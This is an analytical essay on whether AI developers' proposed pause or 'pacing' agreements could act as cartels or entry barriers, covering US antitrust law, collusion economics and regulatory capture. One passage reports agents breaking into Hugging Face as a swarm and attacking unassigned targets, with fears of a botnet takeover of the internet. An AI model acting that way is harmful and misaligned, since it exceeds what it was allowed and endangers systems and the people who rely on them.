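# AI Pause Agreements as Possible Cover for Collusion and Entry Barriers

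## What AI companies have proposed and why antitrust law is involved

In a pause agreement, competing AI developers agree to stop or slow the development or release of their models on safety grounds. Some companies prefer to talk of "pacing", which means continuing development at a chosen, slower speed. Broadly defined, pause agreements include agreements on pacing. During 2026, leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) came out in favour of slowing down. All four are frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for legal room to discuss slowing down with the others.

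The four companies sell competing products, and an agreement among rivals to hold back their products is usually illegal under antitrust law, which protects competition. Holding back products is one of the main ways a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit competition among themselves, makes money. So a slowdown that gives safety researchers more time might also reduce competition and raise the companies' profits.

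### Why a company would want its rivals bound

A company that fears its own models could simply stop building them. Why would it need an agreement?

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark argued that one lab could pause immediately but would achieve little, because the other labs would carry on and the pause would just change who is in front. If the labs that carried on were the least careful, everyone might end up less safe.

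Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each slow down or keep going. If both slow down, both have time to make their models safer and neither loses ground. If only one does, the other takes its customers and its lead. Each is therefore better off keeping going whatever the other does, so both keep going, even though both would prefer that both slow down.

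Developers don't have to be greedy to race each other. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that staying ahead is the safe choice. He also cites a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to halt large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

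Anthropic's offer in June was therefore conditional. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark wrote that this would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others and with settled rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They thought checking would be the hard part because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead from those that paused.

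### What the law forbids

Suppose a town has three bakeries. Together they sell 900 loaves a day at $4 each, and a loaf costs $3 to make, so their joint profit is $900. The owners then agree to bake 200 loaves each instead of 300. With less bread for sale, the price rises to $6. The bakeries now sell 600 loaves at a profit of $3 each, which doubles their joint profit to $1,800. The extra profit comes from customers paying more for the same bread, and some customers go without. Each owner is also tempted to secretly bake a few more loaves, so the three will want some way of checking on one another.

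In the United States, that meeting breaks Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central antitrust statute, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, those words would prohibit many harmless contracts. Courts therefore use two main tests, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains.

The per se rule, the harsher of the two, covers agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the case is essentially over, because the court will not consider a justification. The bakers could not defend themselves by showing that they had given the money to charity. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Courts decide most US antitrust cases this way, and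 defendants have a real chance of winning.

A pause agreement looks like an output limit because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead thinks a court could well apply the per se rule to it, though he does not treat that as certain. The Supreme Court has accepted that some industries cannot exist without agreements among rivals. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the size of the field and the number of players before they can compete. Judges also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of arrangement, and no court has much experience with halted training runs. Even under the rule of reason, however, only benefits to competition count, and it is far from obvious that a lower chance of catastrophe is one.

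Most safety cooperation raises much milder antitrust concerns. Competing labs can test each other's models, report accidents to each other or write common standards without withholding any product. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Such work can still raise antitrust concerns if the companies exchange commercially sensitive information. A pause is harder to defend because its purpose is for competitors to hold back.

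Antitrust penalties are heavy enough to matter even to very large companies. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases collect treble damages, or three times their proven losses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring civil cases, only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones, and state attorneys general, businesses and individual customers can also sue. A friendly administration in Washington is therefore only partial protection, because states and customers can sue even if it doesn't. An antitrust exemption, meaning a statute or official waiver that shields specified cooperation from liability, would protect the companies. Anthropic asked for something weaker in 2024, urging regulators to publish guidance on what safety coordination existing law permits.

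Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to pause does not violate it. Competitors who watch each other closely and end up behaving alike do not necessarily violate it either, because courts have refused to treat that kind of tacit coordination as a violation in itself.

### The Alaga and Schuett scheme

The most developed plan for a pause, in Felstead's judgement, is one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023 as *Coordinated pausing*. As he summarises it, it has five steps:

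1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They stop developing and deploying similar models of their own and hold back related research too.
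4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The third step raises the antitrust problem, because a company whose own models have not failed any test stops work when a competitor's model fails. How many companies must stop depends largely on how the word "similar" is read. A narrow reading might stop almost none of them, while a broad one could stop a whole industry after a single failed test.

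Alaga and Schuett described several ways to implement the scheme, and Felstead examines the legal risk of each. In the voluntary version, developers would pause because the public expects them to. The legal risk is small because there is no agreement, but there is also little assurance that anyone will pause. Anthropic sees the same weakness in acting alone.

In the contractual version, developers sign an agreement to commission a third party to run the tests, tell the other signatories about any failure, and pause until the thresholds are met. Felstead calls the antitrust risk considerable because competitors have promised each other in writing to curtail research, development and supply.

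The mutual-auditor version keeps the promises to pause but removes the contract between rivals. An outside auditor tests every signatory's models and decides when a pause starts and ends. Each developer signs separately with the auditor and agrees to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's has. Felstead finds this more defensible, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective and leave no room for discretion. Those features would at least give the companies an argument that the rule of reason should apply. He doubts that they are enough to resolve the antitrust problem, because one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output even though the two have no contract with each other.

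Alaga and Schuett also considered a legal duty to pause. Companies would then be obeying a statute rather than conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause hold also prove to a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are. These features are firm commitments, notice to the other parties, verification and consequences for cheating. The bakers' cartel likewise soon collapses if they have no way to catch an owner who bakes extra loaves. Because an effective pause agreement and an effective cartel need many of the same features, an outsider can learn little from those features about which of the two an agreement is.

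OpenAI's Charter, its statement of founding principles, predates all of these proposals. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but Felstead observes that assisting the other company would presumably require that company's consent, and at that point there might be an agreement to limit output.

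### From the June essay to the White House accord

On 28 July, after Anthropic's June essay, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures when Nolan (2026) reported on it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

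By September Amodei had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, acting as a swarm and attacking targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

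Amodei's plan had three parts. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what other developers did. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

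Coordination among companies is the part of the plan that raises a problem under Section 1, as Amodei recognized. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This waiver would cover much less than the plan. It would let rivals talk about safety without the talk itself becoming evidence against them, but it would not obviously cover any resulting limit on the rate of progress. Even this smaller request has met resistance, and Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out any exemption.

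The replies came the same day, 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. On 14 September, Altman added that OpenAI would go ahead without first getting an exemption or a new law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

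On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest. The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

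Very little of this amounts to an agreement to slow down. Six companies have agreed to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings, none of which limits how fast anyone builds. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised, in separate announcements, to give evaluators access. The companies' leaders have endorsed slowing down, but the replies that Huamani and Constantin report contain no rate, starting date or test that would trigger a pause. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) was still complaining in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how anyone would implement it.

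Lehane's remark is harder to classify. Several weeks of joint work is more than parallel posting, but whether it was ordinary safety cooperation or the start of a pause agreement depends on what the three companies discussed. The law does not require a signed document, and four subscribers to the companies' chatbots have already sued, arguing that Amodei made a public offer that his rivals publicly accepted.

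The most specific slowdown so far is one Anthropic imposed on itself. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It would also delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that waits on its own faces no liability under Section 1, but it alone bears the disadvantages of waiting. That may be why the wait Anthropic chose for itself is so much shorter than the one it would accept for everyone.

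### Three feared harms, and the question of sincerity

People who distrust a pause agreement fear three things from it: fixed market shares, higher prices and the exclusion of challengers.

If all companies slow down equally, their market shares could become fixed. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Read charitably, this means that no company should lose customers for being careful, but it also fits a market in which the leader keeps its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The company had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public.

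Prices could rise during a pause because a developer that doesn't expect better models from its rivals soon has less reason to cut its prices. Even if the monthly fee stayed the same, subscribers would get less for their money because the model would improve more slowly. In Felstead's cruder examples, two labs might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, or not to undercut each other so that both can afford safety research. Either agreement would be price fixing, and its safety purpose would be no defence.

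Challengers are new or smaller firms that could take business from incumbents, the established firms. A cap on the rate of progress most hurts firms that are behind and trying to catch up. Resident evaluators, outside auditors and board committees also cost money, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb more easily than one with a few dozen staff. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to give evaluators access too. How much that harms challengers would depend heavily on how a government defines "frontier".

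All three harms could come from a sincere agreement as well as from one in which the companies use safety as a pretext. Suppose the bakers are truly frightened of fires and agree to stop baking at night. Bread still becomes scarce and the price still goes to $6, so nobody could tell from the price whether their fear was real. If the ban covers everyone, a newcomer who had planned to win customers with fresh bread at dawn can no longer do so.

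People arguing about AI companies often confuse these two cases. They assume that if Amodei is sincere, there is nothing to worry about, or that if Anthropic would profit, he must be insincere. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine, and he still objects. Stan notes that the subscribers' complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Under the per se rule, the companies' motives would not affect whether they had broken the law.

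The conditional offer made in June also reveals little about motive, because a developer that sincerely fears its models and one that wants a cartel would both say they will stop if the others do. Neither would want to pause alone, since a less careful rival would overtake the first and the second would lose its customers.

The safeguards a pause agreement needs depend on the companies' motives. If safety is a pretext, outsiders need to be able to check that the danger is real, for instance by seeing the test that a model failed. That check would not stop companies in a sincere agreement from overcharging customers and keeping challengers out. Protection against those harms has to come from the agreement's terms: how long the pause lasts, what the companies may discuss during it, and whether a firm that passes the tests may go ahead.

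## Economic theory: how firms could profit from slowing down together

Unlike the three bakeries, which made money by selling less bread, AI labs could profit from slowing down together without selling less. Racing is expensive, and much of that spending may only move customers from one lab to another.

Suppose four equal labs share a market with revenue of 100 per period. Each lab spends either 20 or 10 per period on developing better models, and each lab's share of customers is proportional to its spending.

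| What happens | Revenue | Development spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four race: each lab | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| All four slow down: each lab | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| One races, three slow down: the racer | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| One races, three slow down: each of the others | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One slows down, three race: the slow lab | 14.3 | 10 | 4.3 |

If all four labs slow down, nobody falls behind, so each keeps a quarter of the customers and triples its profit without raising prices. But a lab that breaks the agreement earns 20 instead of 15, and a lab that slows down alone loses more than two fifths of its revenue. Racing is therefore more profitable whatever the others do. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the labs say they face over safety, although the example involves no safety risk.

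The example assumes that customers spend 100 however fast the models improve. If slower progress drove some customers away, the agreement would raise members' profits by less, but it would still raise them as long as revenue stayed above 60. Outsiders also reduce the gain. If a fifth lab stays out and spends 20, it takes a third of the revenue, and each member's profit drops from 15 to 6.7. So the members have a commercial reason to want every competitor bound.

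### Patience and detection

The usual explanation for why a lab would keep such an agreement when cheating pays 20 is that the labs will compete again. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out when that is enough in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. They use the discount factor δ, the value a firm puts today on receiving 1 in the next period. A firm with δ = 0.9 treats 1 next period as worth 0.9 now.

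Suppose the four labs agree to spend 10 each, and to go back to 20 for good if anyone cheats. A lab that keeps the agreement earns 15 in every period, which is worth 15/(1 − δ) today. A lab that cheats earns 20 once and 5 in every later period, worth 20 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

15 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 5δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/3.

In general, with πC for the profit from cooperating, πD for the profit from cheating and πN for the profit with no agreement, the condition is

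δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

One third is low compared with the δ of at least 3/4 that four firms need, by Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, to fix the price of an identical product. Price fixing needs a higher δ because a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, while a lab that cheats on research in this example gets only 40 percent of it.

However, this calculation assumes that the other labs notice the cheating after one period. If they take four, the cheating lab gains an extra 5 in each of those periods, then loses 10 in every later period. Cheating is then unprofitable only if 5(1 − δ⁴) ≤ 10δ⁴, so δ⁴ ≥ 1/3 and δ ≥ 0.76.

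An ordinary company might still pass that test, since a δ of 0.76 corresponds to an interest rate of about 32 percent per period. In AI, the larger threat to the agreement is that the market may not last. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an innovator who might wipe out the existing firms in any period, which makes future profits, and so future punishment, matter less. If labs have a δ of 0.95 and detect cheating after one period, the agreement holds as long as the chance of such an innovator arriving is no more than 65 percent per period. If detection takes four periods, that limit falls to about 20 percent. Labs could be even more tempted to cheat than these figures imply, because the lab that cheats might make the breakthrough itself.

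Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion on research and development is "very unlikely" because it is hard to monitor, results are uncertain and projects take a long time. This is a serious objection to treating a pause as a cartel, but a pause agreement is meant to improve monitoring. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making commitments to pacing verifiable. If evaluators cut the detection time from four periods to one, the patience required would fall from 0.76 to 1/3, whether labs feared their models or only wanted to save money.

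The same fraction appears in the theory of restraint between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) derives a condition for a country to comply with an agreement to hold back AI: monitoring must be fast enough, relative to the gain from cheating, to keep the chance of getting away with it low. If the four labs' profits replace the countries' payoffs, monitors would have to catch a cheat in time at least one time in three. Monitoring must also be worth its cost, so in this example it could cost each lab at most 10 per period, which is the whole gain from slowing down.

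### Who keeps which share

The four labs above were equal, so they had no reason to argue about who should slow down by how much. Real labs differ. Suppose four labs have computing power of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and agree that none may grow by more than 10 percent a year. If each grows by the full 10 percent, after a year they have 44, 33, 22 and 11, and their shares of the total are still 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. At this rate the smallest lab can never catch up, and its gap to the largest has grown from 30 to 33. This is a form of grandfathering, which means setting each firm's allowance according to its past output or use.

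Now suppose the labs agree on a common ceiling of 40. The leader has to stop adding computing power, while the others can keep growing until they reach the ceiling. If they can double their computing power each year, the labs have 40, 40, 40 and 20 after one year, and 40 each after two. The leader's share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent.

Both rules slow the leader, but a leader that cares about its share will much prefer the percentage limit. That limit also makes a cartel easier to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that when firms have unequal capacity, the largest has the most to gain from undercutting the others and the least to fear from their retaliation. Giving each firm a market share in proportion to its capacity keeps the largest firm in the cartel.

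Rules of this kind can also backfire. In the German coal cartel of the 1920s, each member's quota was a percentage of its productive capacity, so members built more capacity to get larger quotas. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard 2009), a survey of markets where firms collude on some things and compete on others, cites an estimate that capacity ended up about 25 percent above the highest output of the boom. Labs that expected a percentage limit would have a similar reason to buy as many chips as they could before the base date.

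Two recent models disagree about whether the common ceiling is at least as safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which the danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. In the model's peaceful outcome, the leader can hold back while the follower races to catch up, which adds no danger, and both then advance at the speed of safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead adds up the danger from every lab. With the danger from each lab's frontier models held fixed, more labs mean more total risk in every case Gan calculates. A leader could therefore oppose the ceiling out of sincere concern for safety, and its opposition would also protect its market share.

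### Cooperating on research while competing on price

The terms of a pause agreement would restrict AI development but not prices. Economists have studied agreements like this, in which firms coordinate on some decisions and compete on others, since the 1980s, and their findings depend heavily on which decisions the firms coordinate.

In *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, Fershtman and Gandal (1994) looked at firms that fix prices but still compete in other ways. In the model, as set out by Steen and Sørgard, two firms first build capacity and then sell an identical product. If they collude on price, they share sales in proportion to capacity. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 0.1 and the quantity demanded is 1 minus the price. Under full competition, the price is 0.40 and each firm earns 0.090. If the firms fix the price, it rises to 0.50, but each builds 0.625 units of capacity to win a larger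 share of sales and uses only 0.25 units. Each then earns 0.0625, less than under full competition.

A lab cartel that fixed only subscription prices could lose its gains in the same way, by spending more on the race for better models. An agreement to limit development prevents that extra spending. Steen and Sørgard mention an argument that US tobacco firms earned more after the 1970 ban on television advertising because it ended a costly fight over market share.

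Agreeing on research first and then competing in the market works differently. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that choose how much cost-reducing research to do and then how much to sell. A share of each firm's findings, β, leaks to the other, ranging from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Firms that choose their research jointly earn at least as much as they would by choosing separately, since they could always agree to do what they would have done anyway.

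Whether customers gain depends on β. The table below applies their formulas to a market where the price is 100 minus the quantity sold, a unit costs 60 to make before any research, and research effort x costs each firm x².

| | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Price, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Price, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete on research and sales | 10.5 | 64.9 | 7.0 | 64.9 |
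| Firms cooperate on research only | 6.3 | 68.3 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| Firms cooperate on research and sales | 7.3 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 66.4 |

When less than half of the benefit of a firm's research leaks to its rival (β < 0.5), firms do research mainly to gain an advantage over each other, so firms that cooperate do less of it and customers pay more. When more than half leaks, each firm working alone does too little research because its rival gets much of the benefit. Firms that cooperate do more, and customers pay less. The original article had an error in its ranking for low leakage, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum. In the corrected ranking, firms that compete on everything do the most research and come closest to the social ideal when β is 0.4 or less.

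The erratum also notes that general, early-stage research tends to leak to other firms more than applied development does. If that holds for AI, it supports letting labs do safety research together, since much of that work is useful to everyone. It does not support a joint limit on capabilities, because the favourable result in the model comes from firms choosing to do more research, and a pause agreement commits them to doing less.

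An agreement on research might also lead to price fixing. Steen and Sørgard describe a model by Stephen Martin in which a firm that breaks a price agreement also loses its research partnership, which makes the price agreement easier to sustain. If the four labs in the earlier example have a δ of 0.7, they can sustain the slowdown but not price fixing, which requires 3/4. Fixing prices would add 5 to each lab's profit per period, and a lab that undercut the others could take all 20 for one period. It would gain 15 now and lose future profits worth 11.7 today, so it would cheat. If cutting prices also restarted the development race, the lab would lose future profits worth 35. It would gain only 20 even if it cheated on both agreements at once, so it would keep both.

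There is little evidence that this happens. Steen and Sørgard found almost no direct tests of whether firms collude on research while competing on price. They report a study by Goeree and Helland, who found that fewer US firms joined research ventures after the government began offering leniency to cartel members who confessed. This would be expected if some of the ventures had been helping firms to fix prices, but Steen and Sørgard caution that other changes could explain it.

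### Would a pause raise prices?

A pause in training might well lower AI prices at first. Bakers can raise the price of bread by agreeing to sell less of it, but labs that stop training new models can keep serving their existing ones, and they will have spare chips to do it with.

In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. He calculates that the best common limit for all labs, if it could delay the most advanced systems by at most 12 months, would cut capability research to 7.7 percent. With safety research unchanged, that would leave about 87 percent for customers, almost double the original share. If the labs still compete for those customers, that much extra capacity should push prices down.

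But labs might not use the extra capacity. They could leave chips idle, order fewer of them or quietly agree not to start a price war. Gan points out that his model doesn't include prices or demand, so he cannot show that users would benefit from the extra capacity. He thinks the model supports distinguishing limits on research from agreements on price or output, but doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

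The type of pause also matters. If the labs hold back models they have already trained, they free much less computing power than if they stop training, and they withhold a finished product. For users, this type of pause is most like the bakers' empty shelves.

A pause can also leave users worse off when prices fall, because prices might have fallen further without it. Suppose a task costs a user $10 today. With a pause and plenty of spare chips, it costs $7 a year from now, while continued racing would have produced a better model that did it for $4. The user pays $3 more than they would have without the pause, and a regulator who watched only for price increases would miss this loss.

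Users would probably pay more for a given result during a pause than if the race had continued, and the difference would grow the longer the pause lasted. Prices would not necessarily rise from their level before the pause.

### When slowing down helps the public

In the account so far, the labs want a slowdown only to save money. In the opposing account, racing is dangerous, each lab ignores most of the danger it creates, and an agreement makes the labs behave more as the public would want.

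Gan gives the most detailed version. In his model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A racing lab will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by about 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 is enough for the three labs deciding together. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, which accounts for 0.075 of the racing lab's figure.

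In his main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 percent. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the chance falls only to 57 percent. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, without a speed limit, would lower the chance only to 54 percent, because the labs would race harder.

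These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that his labs race at the speed he assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the gain is much smaller.

In Gan's model, the safe agreement is also the profitable one. The common rule is the speed that maximises the three labs' joint payoff, so a cartel would choose it too. That payoff includes the risk to the labs' own businesses, but not the harm to everyone else or users' loss from waiting.

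A slowdown that profits the labs can leave the public better or worse off. In the four-lab example, the slowdown saves the labs a total of 40 per period. Suppose that users lose 60 per period by getting better models later, and that a disaster would do 5,000 worth of harm to people outside the labs. If the slowdown lowers the chance of disaster in each period by 2 percentage points, it prevents an expected harm of 100, and the public is 40 better off. If it lowers the chance by 1 point, it prevents an expected harm of only 50, and the public is 10 worse off. The break-even point is 1.2 points. Joint restraint benefits the public when the expected harm it prevents is greater than users' loss from the delay.

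If the labs' savings count as part of society's gain, the slowdown breaks even at a lower threshold of 0.4 points, provided the engineers and chips it frees do something useful elsewhere. Most competition authorities, according to Steen and Sørgard, look at consumer welfare, while regulators of a single industry tend to look at total welfare, so the two could reach opposite verdicts on the same pause.

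The labs gain 40 in each of these cases, so they would sign the agreement whether the slowdown lowered the danger by 2 points, by 1 point or not at all.

### Why both kinds of lab want a binding agreement

A binding, verified agreement would suit a lab with either motive, as would Anthropic's conditional offer in June. A lab that only wants to save money needs protection against a rival that cheats to earn 20, and a lab that fears a catastrophe would achieve little by acting alone. In Gan's scenario, it would achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would.

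Fudenberg and Koh show that the danger could be great enough for labs to hold back without any agreement. In their model, firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end. With one set of numbers from their paper, racing is the only stable outcome if the effective danger is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, a firm does better to slow down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

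That result assumes the firms can see each other's progress. When firms' new models stay hidden from rivals for a while, racing can persist at any level of danger. At middle levels of danger, restraint lasts only if rivals discover the models soon enough. Firms that fear the danger would therefore still ask for verification, and often for some assurance about what the others will do.

So a request for a binding, verified slowdown should not change anyone's estimate of the labs' motives. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the labs wanted cartel profits should still think so after hearing the request.

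The two accounts differ about what happens after signing. A lab that wants cartel profits keeps the money it saves on development and has no reason to end the slowdown, while a lab that fears its models can use the time for safety research. In Gan's model, a lab free to choose would move its spare computing power into that research, and every month of it makes the later, more capable models less dangerous.

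## Theories of regulatory capture and of rules that burden rivals

Four labs that agree to slow down cannot make a fifth lab join them, but a government could. In the earlier example, a fifth lab that kept racing cut each member's profit from 15 to 6.7. If a law made the fifth lab slow down too, the five would split the revenue of 100 equally and each would make a profit of 10. If the law instead kept the fifth lab out of the market, the other four would each make 15 again. They would therefore gain most from an entry barrier, which is a cost or restriction that only new firms face or that established firms can bear more easily.

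Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation toward its own interest and away from the public's. Theories of capture try to explain why a government would pass laws that favor the industry over the public. The related theory of raising rivals' costs explains why a company might want a law that also raises its own costs.

### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

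Suppose a challenger expects to earn 50 from a market that costs 40 to enter. It gains 10 by entering, so it enters. If a new rule makes every developer pay 15 for safety audits, entering would cost 55 and the challenger stays out. An incumbent that would have lost 30 to the challenger also pays 15 for audits, but it keeps the 30, so the rule leaves it 15 better off.

The incumbent does not gain from every such rule:

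| Cost of complying, per firm | Does the challenger enter? | Incumbent's gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | −5 |
| 15 | No | 15 |
| 25 | No | 5 |
| 35 | No | −5 |

If the rule's cost is between 10 and 30, the incumbent has a commercial reason to support it despite also having to obey it. A lower cost does not keep the challenger out, and a higher cost is more than the incumbent saves.

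Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive a competitor out. A large firm that cuts prices loses money on everything it sells and may never earn it back. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because the rival sells less and the large firm can raise its price or sell more. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

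In their model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its original output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. For example, if a yearly audit costs $50 million, it adds $1 per subscriber for a company with 50 million subscribers and $100 per subscriber for one with 500,000. If the small companies leave the market and the large one can then charge each subscriber $3 more a year, it gains $100 million a year after paying for its audit.

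An audit fee is mostly a fixed cost, which does not grow with each customer. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that early work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, those that rise with each customer served. A fixed cost harms competition mainly when it drives out small firms or keeps new ones from entering, as in the entry example.

The example has only one incumbent, however. If four incumbents shared the loss of 30 equally, the challenger would cost each of them 7.5, while the audits would cost each of them 15, so none of them would want the rule for commercial reasons. They might want it if they had already decided to pay for audits, as the signatories of the White House accord have. A law that required the same audits of every company would cost them little extra and could still keep a challenger out. But a company that sincerely believed in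 audits would probably also adopt them first and then ask for a law.

A pause can keep a challenger out even without audits. If the challenger's idle staff and chips cost it 2 a month, a pause of more than five months costs it more than the 10 it expected to gain from entering. Incumbents have idle staff too, but they can pay them from sales of their existing models. Economists have studied how often safety rules keep firms out of other industries.

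### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of users

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. He explained why an elected government would pass a rule that harms most of its voters by pointing to the effort and expense of taking part in politics.

Suppose a slowdown costs each of 100 million subscribers $12 a year, and four labs gain the whole $1.2 billion, or $300 million each. A subscriber who spends an afternoon reading the bill and writing to a senator loses more than $12 worth of time. A lab can hire lawyers, economists and lobbyists and still gain far more than it spends. Subscribers also can't vote on the slowdown by itself, because they elect a representative who takes positions on hundreds of issues. A representative who refuses the labs angers a few determined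 opponents and gets very little gratitude from subscribers.

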